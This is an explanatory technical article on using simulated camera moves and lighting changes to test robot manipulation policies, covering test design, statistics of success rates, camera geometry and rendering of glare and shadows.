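# Camera and Lighting Changes as Failure Tests for Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation

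## What is being tested when a simulated camera or lamp is changed?

A robot manipulation policy is a learned program that turns camera images into movements of a robot arm, so that the arm can do tasks such as putting a banana in a bowl or opening a drawer. Researchers often measure such policies in a physics simulator, which draws the scene, carries out the commanded movements and checks whether the task was completed. A camera or lighting test repeats that measurement after moving the simulated camera or altering the simulated lamps, with the rest of the task unchanged. If success drops sharply, the policy depended on how the scene looked during training. Everyday use will eventually expose that dependence, because people bump cameras, remount them on other platforms or hold them in the hand, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*.

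### From demonstrations to a rollout

Developers usually make such a policy by imitation learning. A person repeatedly steers the robot through the task by remote control while a computer logs the camera images and the commands. A neural network then learns to output the logged command when it receives the logged images. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, takes hundreds to thousands of demonstrations, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that starts from a network pretrained on images and text and is then trained on robot demonstrations.

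A typical VLA receives an image from a scene camera, which views the workspace from outside the robot, and often a second image from a wrist camera, which is mounted on the arm near the gripper. It also receives a written instruction and proprioception, the robot's readings of its own joint angles and gripper position. It outputs an action, which Li and colleagues write as seven numbers: three for the gripper's change of position, three for its change of orientation, and one for how far it opens. The movements are defined relative to the robot's base, not the camera, which causes much of the trouble when the camera moves.

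A rollout is one attempt at a task. The simulator places the robot and objects in a starting state and renders images. The policy then returns one action or a short sequence of them, and the simulator moves the arm, computes how the objects respond and renders new images. This repeats until a coded check finds the task complete or time runs out. The success rate is the share of rollouts that end in completion, so it depends partly on the time limit. The TRI LBM Team found that its policies turned a mug upright less often in simulation than on a real robot, but when the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real attempts, the real success rate was similarly low.

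### One camera pose, one set of lamps

Robot demonstrations mostly vary less in viewpoint and lighting than photographs from the internet, because researchers build and control the scenes in which they record them, as Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) observed in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*. Their own real-robot dataset held more than 115,000 demonstrations with over 100 objects, all recorded with the same camera orientation. Adding viewpoints requires more cameras or more sessions, and Li and colleagues call large-scale collection from many views prohibitively expensive.

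Extra camera views are easy to generate in a simulator, but training views are often restricted deliberately. *THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) requires entrants to train on 100 demonstrations per task that include none of the changes used in the test, in order to see how a policy handles conditions it has never met. The camera pose and lighting used in training are the nominal condition, and every change is measured relative to them.

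Training with a single camera pose also allows a shortcut. Each spot in the picture always corresponds to the same spot on the table, so a network can map a can's pixel position directly to an arm movement without representing where the camera is. Li and colleagues describe the camera's position relative to the robot as a hidden variable that the input never includes and that training fixes at one value in the network's weights. If the lighting is also constant, the network can rely on particular colours and brightness levels in a similar way.

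### The same task in a different picture

In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) write the image as o = h(s, c), where s is the physical state of the scene, c is the camera configuration and h is the renderer. Moving the camera from its nominal configuration c₀ to a new one c₁ changes the image from h(s, c₀) to h(s, c₁), while the state, instruction, proprioception and correct action stay the same. Adding a variable λ for the lamps gives o = h(s, c, λ), and a lighting test changes only λ.

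Changing one thing at a time matters because everyday changes happen together. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies did worse on new kitchen counters, but it was unclear whether the counters' appearance or height was the cause. A different height requires the robot to move differently, while a different colour doesn't.

Pumacay and colleagues call this situation covariate shift, a term from statistics. The inputs x have a different distribution at test time than in training, p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), but the distribution of right actions for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. This definition fits camera and lighting changes better than some of the other changes in *THE COLOSSEUM*. For example, the suite varies the mass of objects, and a heavier object may need a firmer grip, which would change the right action.

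Even for a camera change, whether the right action given x stays the same depends on whether x stands for the scene or the image. Suppose a can appears near the left edge of the image. If the camera looks out from behind the robot, the arm should move to the robot's left; if the camera faces the robot from across the table, the arm should move to its right. If the two images show only the can on a bare table, they could match pixel for pixel and still require opposite movements, so moving the camera can change the right action for a given image even though the right action for the scene stays the same. Including the robot's base in both images removes the ambiguity, because each image then shows where its camera is.

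A fair test must therefore be solvable, meaning that the new images still contain enough information to determine the right action. When the camera moves, the relevant objects must stay in view, along with something that reveals the camera's pose relative to the robot. In *Do You Know Where Your Camera Is?*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) ask how a policy could recover that pose when the robot is barely visible. They built two versions of six simulated tasks, one with the robot fixed relative to the table and floor, and the other with those relations shuffled so that the background no longer revealed the camera's pose. A standard imitation policy did worse in the shuffled version of all six tasks, which shows that some of its apparent skill at handling new viewpoints comes from using the background to locate the camera.

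A failure under changed lighting counts as a weakness in the policy only if the image still shows enough detail for the task. As an extreme case, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaced every camera image with a black frame, and success fell almost to zero. That confirms that the policies use their cameras, but it is not a weakness. Neither is a failure in milder settings where glare (highlights so bright that surface detail is lost) covers the object to be grasped.

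A policy that succeeds from the same kind of images is better evidence that a setting is still solvable than a replay of recorded actions. Huang and colleagues trained such a policy on re-rendered views. Using a single scene image, the instruction and proprioception, it completed most of a large set of tasks with moved cameras, so these inputs contained enough information for most of those tasks. Fei and colleagues used replay to build training data, running the original commands in altered scenes and keeping the attempts that worked. But replay doesn't use the images, so it shows only that the original actions still work, which moving a camera or changing a lamp would not affect.

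A wrist camera makes the results harder to interpret. When only the scene camera moves, the wrist image is unaffected, and a policy may complete the task using that image alone. Huang and colleagues therefore blank out the wrist image in training and testing, so their success rates cannot be compared with ordinary scores on the same tasks. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) keeps both cameras and moves one while the other stays fixed. Interpreting a score requires knowing which setup was used, because the first tests how the policy handles the scene image and the second tests whether the robot as built would cope.

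### Why simulators suit the test

On a real table, nobody can put a can back exactly where it was. Xie and colleagues changed the light with LED lamps and coloured filters, changed the view by turning the robot's head, and ran 12 attempts for each new condition. In their simulator they drew 100 new values for each property. Yang, Eppner and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* that simulation allows systematic, precise and repeatable variation.

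A simulator can repeat a scene exactly because it stores the full physical state, which it can render again with only the camera or the lamps changed. Huang and colleagues did this with 2,000 recorded episodes and obtained 338,575 pairs of images, each showing one state from two camera poses. Jiang and colleagues fixed the simulator's random seeds to give every policy the same starting positions and noise. They ran 1,500 simulated rollouts for most of their settings, and 21 rollouts on their real robot.

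In a rollout, though, the match is exact only at the first image, because the policy's own movements determine which states follow. A reach that starts slightly wrong can take the gripper to a place no demonstration covered, where the next action is likely to be worse. Errors can compound in this way until a small misjudgement of position ends in complete failure, so a success rate measures the whole loop of images and actions.

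Test suites built on these methods have grown from KitchenShift (2021), with seven kinds of change on three tasks, to the Factor World suite of Xie and colleagues, with 11 kinds on 19 tasks, and *THE COLOSSEUM*, with 14 kinds on 20 tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* expanded the 40 tasks of LIBERO, a popular simulated tabletop benchmark, into 10,030 altered versions. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) used *RoboLab* to test policies trained on real-robot data under perturbations.

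### How far to trust a success rate

Each rollout ends in success or failure, so the success rate over n rollouts is an estimate of the true rate p, with a 95% interval of roughly ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). When p is near 50%, the interval is about ±31 percentage points with 10 rollouts and ±10 points with 100. *RoboLab* (Yang et al.), which used 10 rollouts per task, gives nearly the same figures and advises at least 100 for any claim about a single task. Pooling many tasks narrows the interval, but the pooled rate then describes that particular mix of tasks.

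The simple formula breaks down at the extremes. For 0 successes in 10 it gives an interval of zero width, as if ten failures proved that success were impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96 its endpoints are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is now the observed rate. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, tabulates the results for ten trials:

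| Successes in 10 | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–28% |
| 5 | 24–76% |
| 8 | 49–94% |
| 10 | 72–100% |

Suppose a policy succeeds in 8 of 10 rollouts under its training lamps and 5 of 10 under new ones. Chance alone could easily produce this 30-point difference. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals for the two success rates overlap from 49% to 76%.

A drop in success rate is harder to estimate than a single rate because both rates being compared are uncertain. With 100 separate rollouts in each condition and rates near 50%, the difference is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, proposes 40 rollouts per kind of change for a rough ranking, and 101 with the change plus 101 without it before claiming that the change did harm. Published tests often use fewer. *THE COLOSSEUM* sets 25 test episodes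 for each change, so a success rate near 50% on one task is uncertain by about 20 points either way. The survey quotes a warning from the TRI LBM Team that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. That team ran 200 simulated rollouts for each combination of task, policy and condition.

Starting both conditions from identical states reduces the number of rollouts needed to compare them. The policy runs twice from each state, once under nominal conditions and once with the camera or lighting changed. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which one rollout succeeds and the other fails, and measures whether they favor one condition more than chance would explain. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives 57 matched pairs as the number needed to detect a 20-point difference between two policies, and the same calculation applies to one policy under two lighting setups. It assumes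 that 30% of pairs disagree, or about 17 pairs, with roughly 14 favoring one condition and 3 favoring the other. Published studies do not report how often pairs actually disagree, so 57 is a planning figure.

These intervals describe one trained network and don't account for variation between training runs. A second run on the same demonstrations may produce a policy with a different weakness, so Huang and colleagues trained their main method three times.

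### A score without its baseline

These tests usually measure the generalization gap, which Xie and colleagues define as the success rate in the training environments minus the success rate after the change. *THE COLOSSEUM* instead ranks policies by the percentage change in success rate. A fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 30% to 10% are both 20 points, but the first policy loses a quarter of its successes and the second loses two thirds. Both measures require the nominal success rate.

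In *RoboLab*, Yang and colleagues tested π0, a widely used VLA, on two simple tasks under four kinds of altered lighting, but their table has no results for the same tasks under default lighting. π0 succeeded in 6.7% of rollouts under coloured light, 70% under dim light, and none with strong shadows or an overexposed image. Without the default-lighting results, we can't tell whether the shadows broke a policy that otherwise works or whether π0 mostly fails at these tasks anyway. The second explanation is plausible because π0 succeeded in only 5% of rollouts across the whole benchmark, but it would make the 70% under dim light the odd result. The missing comparison matters much less for the newer π0.5, which scored at least 90% in all four conditions, so the lighting changes cannot have lowered its success rate much.

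The baseline must also use the same tasks and starting states as the altered runs. *WARP-VLA* (2026), a study of moved wrist cameras, runs the unmoved camera from the same 14 starting states per task as the moved ones, so a difference in success cannot come from easier starts. Fei and colleagues report an unperturbed score for every policy in their first comparison, but for the final benchmark they discarded altered tasks that all or most of their baseline models could solve. The difference between an ordinary LIBERO score and a score on the remaining tasks therefore reflects both the camera or lighting change and the removal of those tasks.

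## What does moving the camera change in the image?

Simulators usually draw camera images with the pinhole model. In this model, light from each point in the scene travels in a straight line through a single point, the camera's centre, and lands on a flat picture. The optical axis is the line that runs from the camera's centre straight out through the middle of the view. If an object lies X metres to the right of that axis and Z metres ahead of the camera, it appears

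u = f × X / Z

pixels to the right of the middle of the picture. The same formula gives its vertical position, with height above the axis in place of X. Z is the object's depth. The focal length in pixels, f, depends on the picture's width W and on the field of view φ, the angle that the picture takes in from side to side:

f = W / (2 tan(φ/2)).

A camera with a 45° field of view and an image 224 pixels wide has a focal length of about 270 pixels, so one pixel covers 3.7 mm at a depth of 1 m. The worked examples below all use this camera.

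### Moving the camera sideways, up and back

If the camera slides 5 cm to the right without turning, every object ends up 5 cm further left relative to it. An object 1 m away moves 270 × 0.05 / 1 = 13.5 pixels to the left in the image, and one 1.5 m away moves 9 pixels. This difference between near and far objects is called parallax. Sliding the old image sideways cannot reproduce the new view, because the can, the far edge of the table and the wall behind it all move by different amounts.

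Raising the camera has different effects depending on whether it also tilts. For example, a camera 71 cm above the table might point down at 45° towards a spot 1 m away. If it rises 5 cm without tilting, the spot drops about 9 pixels in the image. If it also tilts down by about 2° to re-aim at the spot, the spot returns to the centre, and points on the table within 20 cm of it move by at most 2 pixels. A test described only as "camera 5 cm higher" could mean either.

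Larger moves change the image even after the camera is re-aimed. If the same camera rises 30 cm and aims at the spot again, a point 20 cm to the side of the spot moves from 54 pixels off-centre to 44, because the camera is further away. A 10 cm tall can standing on the spot shrinks from 21 pixels high to 14. The extra distance and the steeper view from above contribute about equally to the can's shrinkage.

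Moving the camera straight back shrinks the picture towards its centre, and nearer objects shrink more. If the camera moves back 1 m, an object that was 1 m away appears half as large and half as far from the centre, while an object that was 1.5 m away shrinks by only 40%. Widening the field of view shrinks everything by the same factor at every depth, so it produces no parallax. Fei and colleagues list both changes among their camera perturbations.

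### Turning the camera

Rotating the camera, by contrast, shifts points in the image by an amount that does not depend on their depth. A 3° yaw (a turn to the left or right) moves points near the centre by 270 × tan 3°, or about 14 pixels, whether they are on the table or on the far wall. Near the left and right edges, the shift is 16 or 17 pixels. Pitch (a tilt up or down) has the same effect vertically. Roll rotates the image about its centre, so a 3° roll moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by about 5 pixels and leaves the centre in place.

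Turning a camera about its own centre reveals nothing new except along the border of the image. A single warp of the image can undo the turn exactly, without any knowledge of the scene. A sideways move can't be corrected this way, because the correction for each pixel depends on the depth of whatever appears there.

Test descriptions often don't separate changes in the camera's position from changes in its orientation. Xie and colleagues turned their real robot's head, which mostly rotates the cameras but also shifts them slightly because they aren't exactly on the neck's axis. In their simulator, they varied both position and orientation. They label the change "camera position" in both experiments.

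### How far a memorised reach would miss

Suppose a policy has learned the shortcut described earlier, a fixed link between each pixel and a place on the table. If the camera moves 5 cm to the right, a can 1 m away appears 13.5 pixels too far left. At that depth, 13.5 pixels correspond to 5 cm, so the arm reaches 5 cm to the left of the can. A can 1.5 m away shifts by only 9 pixels, but each pixel covers more of the table at that distance, so the arm again misses by 5 cm. The miss equals the camera's sideways movement at any depth and with any lens.

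A 3° yaw shifts pixels by the same amount at every depth, but the miss grows with distance, from 5 cm at 1 m to 8 cm at 1.5 m. If the camera instead rises by h from a height H above the table without tilting, the memorised link places every point on the table too close to the spot directly below the camera. The error is h/(H + h) of the point's true distance from that spot. In the example above, a 5 cm rise makes the arm reach 4.7 cm short, towards the camera.

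The effect of a 5 cm miss depends on the gripper. Yang and colleagues' simulated robot has a Robotiq 2F-85, a common two-fingered gripper that opens to 85 mm. A 5 cm cube centred between the open fingers has 17.5 mm of room on each side, and a standard drinks can has just under 10 mm. A 5 cm miss along the direction in which the fingers close leaves the centre of any object outside the grip, because it exceeds half the opening (42.5 mm).

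Some tasks, such as pushing a peg into a hole, tolerate far less. *Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MetaFine, a framework for diagnosing why policies fail at such precise tasks, and states that insertion typically needs precision on the order of millimetres. One pixel of the example picture covers 3.7 mm at 1 m, so a camera shift that moves the picture by only a pixel or two could spoil an insertion.

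Real policies probably do better than the pure shortcut, because they can also compare the gripper with the object in the same picture. If the gripper is 80 cm from the camera and the can is 1 m away, moving the camera 5 cm sideways shifts the gripper by 17 pixels and the can by 13.5. The gap between them changes by only about 3.5 pixels, or a little over 1 cm on the table. That error shrinks towards zero as the gripper comes down to the can, so a policy that keeps correcting its reach this way should still work after small camera moves.

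Some evidence suggests that current policies tend to use the shortcut. Fei and colleagues found that several VLAs coped well with extra objects in the scene but did much worse when the target object was moved, and concluded that the policies rely on memorised positions. That experiment does not show exactly what they memorised. A policy that replayed a stored movement would also fail when the target moved, but moving the camera would not affect it. The same policies do fail when the camera moves, so their movements must depend on where things appear in the image.

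### What the test suites call a camera change

The main suites differ widely in how far they move the camera. The last column gives the farthest the camera can move in a straight line within each range if it starts 1 m from the scene.

| Suite | Change of position | Change of orientation | Longest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor World, Xie and colleagues | up to 2.5, 5 or 7.5 cm on each axis | up to 0.025, 0.05 or 0.075 on each quaternion component | 13 cm |
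| *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay and colleagues | up to 0.1 on each axis | up to 0.05 on each Euler angle | 17 cm, if in metres |
| *LIBERO-Plus*, distance, Fei and colleagues | 1.01 to 2 times the original distance | none | 100 cm |
| *LIBERO-Plus*, orbit | 15° to 75° around the scene | follows the orbit | 122 cm |
| *LIBERO-Plus*, orientation | none | 2° to 10° | 0 cm |
| MetaFine, Xu and colleagues | up to 6 cm (moderate) or 12 cm (severe) | up to 6° (moderate) or 12° (severe) | 12 cm |

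Two of these rows need converting to degrees because they give rotation as changes to a quaternion, a set of four numbers that encodes a rotation. If the simulator rescales the altered numbers into a valid rotation, Factor World's narrowest range gives a typical turn of about 3°, and its widest about 9°. With the example camera, a 3° yaw moves objects near the centre by 14 pixels, while a 2.5 cm sideways shift moves an object 1 m away by 7 pixels. So a good part of the difficulty that Xie and colleagues attribute to camera position may come from rotation.

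Pumacay and colleagues give no units for their ranges. Their simulator, CoppeliaSim, works in metres and radians, which would make the limits 10 cm and 2.9°. Degrees would make little sense for the rotation limit, because a turn of 0.05° moves the image by only a quarter of a pixel.

Even the smallest orbit in *LIBERO-Plus* moves the camera more than twice as far as the severe level used by Xu and colleagues. Fei and colleagues describe the perturbations in *LIBERO-Plus* as "modest", while Xu and colleagues mean their severe level as a stress test and place their moderate level near the limit of what a robot would meet in typical use. An orbit carries the camera around a sphere centred on the scene, and for an angle θ and radius r the camera ends up 2r × sin(θ/2) from where it began. At a radius of 1 m, that is 26 cm for 15° and 122 cm for 75°.

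Measuring the camera's movement in centimetres exaggerates the difference, though, because an orbiting camera also turns to keep facing the scene. This turn keeps the centre of the scene fixed in the image, and the rest of the table appears to rotate around it. Any orbit beyond 22.5° would otherwise push the centre out of a 45° field of view. After a 15° orbit to the side, a policy with a memorised link would misplace an object 20 cm from the centre by about 5 cm, roughly the same error as if the camera had slid 5 cm without being re-aimed. After a 75° orbit, it would misplace the same object by 24 cm.

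A single camera score from *LIBERO-Plus* averages over different types and sizes of camera movement. Fei and colleagues balanced the benchmark's 1,599 camera tasks across the sub-types, so the score can combine tasks that move the camera back 1 cm with tasks that orbit it by more than a metre. Mild changes are probably rarer than the published ranges suggest, because the filter that removed tasks most policies could solve would have excluded many of them. Two policies with the same score could fail at different severities, so comparing them requires results for each type and size of movement.

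Graded levels solve only part of this problem, because MetaFine applies a shift and a turn together, and the two can add up or cancel out. At the severe level's maximum, the camera slides 12 cm to one side and yaws 12°. A central object 1 m away then moves 92 pixels in the image if both changes push it in the same direction, but 24 if they oppose each other. The moderate level at its maximum can move the object 45 pixels, so some severe settings disturb the centre of the image less than some moderate ones.

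### One number for a change of pose

Yang and colleagues wanted to relate success to the size of a camera change, so they reduced each change to a single distance:

d = ‖p − p₀‖ + β × θ.

Here p and p₀ are the new and original positions in metres, θ is the angle in radians of the single rotation from the original orientation to the new one, and β is a weight, set to 1. A 5 cm shift gives d = 0.05, and a 3° turn gives d = 0.052.

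With β = 1, a shift and a turn with the same d also move an object in the image by about the same amount if the object is 1 m away. A sideways shift t moves the object by about f × t / Z pixels, while a small yaw θ moves it by about f × θ. These are equal when t = Z × θ, so the matching β is the object's depth in metres. A β of 1 therefore suits a scene camera about 1 m from the table. For an object 20 cm away, a 5 cm shift moves it 68 pixels, while a 3° yaw still moves it 14, although d is nearly the same for both.

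The value d also ignores the direction of a camera change. If a camera slides 12 cm to the right and turns 6.8° to the left, an object 1 m away in the middle of the picture stays there. If the camera turns 6.8° to the right instead, the object moves 66 pixels, yet d is 0.24 in both cases. A roll also counts as much as a yaw of the same angle, even though the roll leaves the centre of the picture in place. A plot of success against d therefore mixes harmless and damaging changes at every value of d. It can show that large changes tend to do more harm than small ones, but not which movements cause the harm. Reporting the shift along each axis and the three angles separately would avoid this.

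### Objects hidden or out of frame

Some camera changes remove information by moving part of the scene out of the image. At a depth of 1 m, the example camera's view covers 41 cm on each side of its optical axis. The Factor World table, which is 70 cm by 40 cm, would fit with about 6 cm to spare at each end if its centre were at that depth. When the camera yaws 10°, the largest turn in *LIBERO-Plus*, the view on one side ends 22 cm from the old centre, so an object 25 cm out on that side is no longer visible. When MetaFine's largest shift and turn move the scene in the same direction, the view on that side ends only 7 cm from the old centre.

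Moving the camera also changes which objects hide one another, though rotating it in place does not. An upright object of height h hides a strip of table behind it that is h / tan β long, where β is now the angle at which the line of sight slopes down past the top of the object. A can 12 cm tall hides 12 cm of table when the line of sight slopes at 45°, 21 cm at 30° and 7 cm at 60°. An orbit that lowers the camera by 15° can therefore hide a small object that was visible, and one that raises it can reveal a hidden one. A sideways orbit can put the robot's own arm between the camera and the target.

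A simulator can test for both problems because it stores the position of every object. It can render a mask from the new camera pose, with each pixel labelled by the object it shows, and count the pixels that belong to the target. A count of zero means the target is out of frame or fully hidden. Comparing the count with the one from the nominal camera also shows partial losses. The check needs to cover more than the first image because the arm may hide the target during the reach. Replaying a recorded success and rendering a mask at every step would catch this. The same procedure works for the destination and for the parts of the robot that reveal where the camera is.

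In Xu and colleagues' task definitions, grasping a named part requires the target object to be visible and within reach. But MetaFine moves the camera only after setting up the scene, so this requirement ensures that the target is visible during the test only if the software checks it again from the new camera pose.

Without a check that the object is visible, the results don't show whether a camera task is difficult or impossible. Fei and colleagues grade their tasks by how many of four VLAs solve them, and the hardest level contains the tasks that none solved. A camera task could be in that level because the policies are weak or because the object doesn't appear in the scene image.

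### Moving a wrist camera on its mount

A wrist camera moves with the arm, so during training the policy receives pictures from many positions. But the camera's position relative to the gripper never varies. The fingertips always appear at the same pixels for a given opening, and an object ready to be grasped always appears in the same place between them. Shifting the camera on its mount changes its position relative to the gripper but leaves the scene camera's position relative to the robot's base unchanged.

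The shifts in the image are also larger with a wrist camera, and they grow as the hand approaches the object. With the example lens, moving the mount 1 cm sideways shifts an object 30 cm from the camera by 9 pixels. When the camera is 15 cm from the object, the shift is 18 pixels. With a scene camera, the shift stays the same throughout the reach as long as neither the camera nor the object moves.

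If the camera mount has moved, a policy that steers until the object reaches its usual pixel will stop with the hand off target. A sideways shift of 2 cm leaves the hand 2 cm off at any distance, and the direction of the error turns with the wrist. The error from a rotated mount shrinks as the camera approaches the object, so a 3° turn amounts to 1.6 cm at a distance of 30 cm but only 0.8 cm at 15 cm. A policy that compares the object with the fingertips, rather than with a fixed place in the picture, could cancel most of either error, since the fingertips and the object are at nearly the same depth when the fingers close.

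*RoboLab* is one of the few suites that moves both kinds of camera. Yang and colleagues found that successful rollouts clustered where the wrist camera was close to its usual pose, while the scene camera could be further from its own. They concluded that the policies depend critically on the wrist camera. However, they measured pose changes for both cameras using the distance d with the same β. For the same sideways shift, an object 20 cm from the wrist camera moves five times as many pixels in the image as one 1 m from the scene camera. Some of the extra sensitivity may therefore come from geometry rather than a greater reliance on the wrist image. Either way, a wrist camera mounted a few centimetres off is a bigger risk than a scene camera that is off by the same amount.

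## How do light intensity and colour temperature produce glare and faint shadows?

Changing the lamps alters the image's pixel values but, unlike moving the camera, doesn't change where objects appear. A short calculation produces those values and also explains glare and faint shadows.

### How a renderer computes a pixel

For each pixel, the renderer finds the surface point in view and adds up the light that this point sends towards the camera. A simple version of the sum, known as the Phong model, is

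L = ρ × (A + V × D × cos θ) + V × S × (cos α)ⁿ.

A is ambient light, which reaches every surface equally from all directions. D is diffuse light from a lamp, which a matt surface scatters evenly, so the surface looks equally bright from every camera position. θ is the angle at which the surface tilts away from the lamp, and ρ is the reflectance, the share of ambient and diffuse light that the surface reflects.

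The last term is specular light, the mirror-like part of the reflection, with strength S. It peaks when the camera is where a mirror would send the lamp's light and fades as the angle α from that direction grows. A higher n means a smoother surface and a tighter highlight. The highlight falls to half strength 21° from its peak at n = 10 and 7° from its peak at n = 100. V is 1 if the lamp's light reaches the point and 0 if something blocks it, which creates a shadow. The renderer computes the sum separately for red, green and blue.

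L has no upper limit, but an ordinary image stores each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255. The conversion is

p = round(255 × min(1, g × L)),

where g is the exposure, a gain that applies to the whole picture. Every value above full scale becomes 255, an effect known as clipping. Most image formats also apply a curve that gives dark tones more of the 256 levels. The examples below leave that curve out except where they mention it.

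### Rasterised and ray-traced light

MuJoCo, the simulator behind Factor World and LIBERO, rasterises its images. It projects each surface onto the image and applies a lighting formula much like the one above. Light does not bounce between objects, and ambient light is a single value in a settings file, so the table under the rim of a bowl receives as much ambient light as the open table.

Isaac Sim, on which *RoboLab* runs, can trace rays instead. It follows light paths backwards from the camera, through one or more bounces, to the lamps. Much of the ambient light then comes from the walls and the table. The gap under the bowl darkens, and shiny surfaces reflect nearby objects. A single ray per pixel picks up the colour of only one object and leaves hard, jagged edges, according to *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (Elmquist, Serban and Negrut, 2022), a study of which parts of a camera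 model affect image recognition. The study's standard images use four rays per pixel.

As a result, doubling a lamp's brightness can affect shadows differently in the two kinds of simulator. In the rasterised formula, doubling D does not change A, so shadows stand out more. In a ray-traced room with no other light source, doubling the lamp's brightness also doubles the light that bounces into the shadows, so they stay just as dark relative to their surroundings.

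### Highlights that depend on the camera

A specular highlight appears where a surface is angled to reflect a lamp's light straight into the camera. On a flat table, each lamp has only one such point. The curved side of a shiny can faces many directions, so a highlight nearly always appears somewhere on it.

Elmquist and colleagues simulated an indoor lab under two lighting setups, keeping the floor's material the same. One white overhead lamp produced no highlights on the floor, but 20 white lamps imitating the real lab's ceiling lights did. The floor reflected the lab's traffic cones equally well under both setups, so the lamps alone caused the difference. A test that varies only the strength of one lamp could therefore miss glare that ordinary ceiling lights would cause.

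Highlights also move when the camera moves. If the camera is at height h above the table and the lamp is at height H, sliding the camera sideways by t slides the highlight across the table by t × H/(H + h). For the example camera, 71 cm above the table, and a lamp at twice that height, a 5 cm slide moves the highlight 3.3 cm. Shadows stay where they are on the table. A camera test can therefore move glare onto the target without any change to the lamps.

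The highlight usually has the lamp's colour rather than the object's. A red can under a white lamp has a white highlight, and any lettering beneath it disappears where the highlight clips.

### Overexposure

The second kind of glare occurs when surfaces reach or exceed the brightest value the image can store, regardless of mirror angles. Suppose a pale box and the table under it sit at 0.5 and 0.6 of full scale. They are stored as 128 and 153, so the edge between them is visible. If the light doubles, they reach 1.0 and 1.2, and both are stored as 255. The edge disappears, and no later processing can recover it from that image.

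As the light increases, the brightness difference across the edge first grows, from 25 levels to 42 at 1.67 times the original strength, where the brighter surface clips. The difference then shrinks quickly and reaches zero at twice the original strength. A test that stops at 1.6 times the original strength would show no harm from brightening, and one that starts at twice that strength would show the edge already missing.

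Bright light distorts colours before it turns them white, because the red, green and blue channels each clip separately at 1.0. When the light doubles, an orange surface with values of 0.9, 0.45 and 0.1 turns yellow, with values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2. Real cameras often reduce their exposure automatically in bright light, but a simulated camera does so only if its developers add this step.

### Faint shadows

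A shadow on a matt table receives ambient light but no light from the lamp. If D now stands for the lamp's light after the tilt factor cos θ, the lit table has brightness ρ(A + D) and the shadow has ρA. A common measure of contrast divides the difference between two brightnesses by their sum:

C = (ρ(A + D) − ρA) / (ρ(A + D) + ρA) = D / (2A + D).

The table's reflectance cancels out of the contrast. With A = 0.2 and D = 0.6, the contrast is 0.60 and the shadow is a quarter as bright as the table around it. With A = 0.6 and D = 0.2, the contrast is 0.14 and the shadow is three quarters as bright. The lit table is equally bright in both cases because A + D is 0.8, so a setting that specifies only the table's brightness could produce either shadow.

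Multiplying A and D by the same factor leaves C unchanged, because the factor also cancels. This stops being true at very low and very high brightness when the result is stored as whole numbers up to 255. The table below gives the stored values for a surface that reflects half the light.

| All lights multiplied by | Lit table and shadow (A = 0.2, D = 0.6) | Contrast | Lit table and shadow (A = 0.6, D = 0.2) | Contrast |
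|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 2 and 1 | 0.33 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| 1/10 | 10 and 3 | 0.54 | 10 and 8 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 102 and 26 | 0.59 | 102 and 77 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 204 and 51 | 0.60 | 204 and 153 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 255 and 102 | 0.43 | 255 and 255 | 0 |

The faint shadow disappears in very dim light because rounding gives it the same pixel value as the table, and in very bright light because both clip to the maximum value. The strong shadow remains visible throughout. With sRGB, the usual curve for dark tones, the faint shadow would still be distinct after the fifty-fold cut in light, at level 18 against the table's 22, but the curve does not prevent clipping.

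Extra lamps also weaken shadows, because each lamp lights the areas that the others leave dark. If N equal lamps light the table and an object blocks one of them, the contrast is D / (2A + (2N − 1)D). Even without ambient light, the contrast is only 0.20 for three lamps and 0.03 for twenty. Tilting a lamp from overhead to 60° off the vertical halves its light on the table, which lowers the strong shadow's contrast from 0.60 to 0.43. The tilt also lengthens the shadow.

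### What a shadow reveals about height and contact

A single image leaves an object's height ambiguous. If a camera looks down at 45°, a fingertip 5 cm above the table covers the same pixel as a spot on the table 5 cm further away. A shadow helps separate the two cases. When light arrives at an angle e above the horizontal, an object at height h casts its shadow h / tan e to the side of the point directly below it. The gap between object and shadow shrinks as the object comes down and reaches zero when it touches the table.

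The edge of the shadow carries similar information if the lamp is wide. With a 30 cm wide lamp panel 1.5 m above the table, a fingertip 10 cm up casts a shadow whose edge is blurred over about 2 cm. At a height of 2 cm, the blur is only 4 mm. Ray tracing can reproduce this sharpening, while simple rasterised shadows are about equally blurred at every height.

A policy that has learned to judge height from shadows can misjudge it when the lamp moves. Suppose the light arrived at 60° above the horizontal in training and now arrives at 45°. A fingertip 10 cm above the table now casts its shadow 10 cm to the side, which at the old angle would have meant a height of 17 cm. The shadow is still a reliable sign of contact, because the gap between it and the fingertip closes at the table wherever the lamp is.

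These calculations show what information is available, but not whether current policies use it. Proprioception already gives the gripper's height, so shadows should matter most for things the robot's joint sensors cannot measure, such as the underside of a peg in its grip or the top of a stack. Strong shadows also carry a risk, because their dark edges could look like the edges of objects. *RoboLab* (Yang et al.) adds a strong directional lamp, so that the moving robot casts shadows during the rollout.

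### Colour temperature

A lamp's colour temperature is the temperature, in kelvin, at which an ideal glowing body would give off light of the same colour. Incandescent bulbs are near 2,700 K and look orange, while daylight is around 6,500 K. The renderer converts the temperature into a multiplier for each of the lamp's red, green and blue light.

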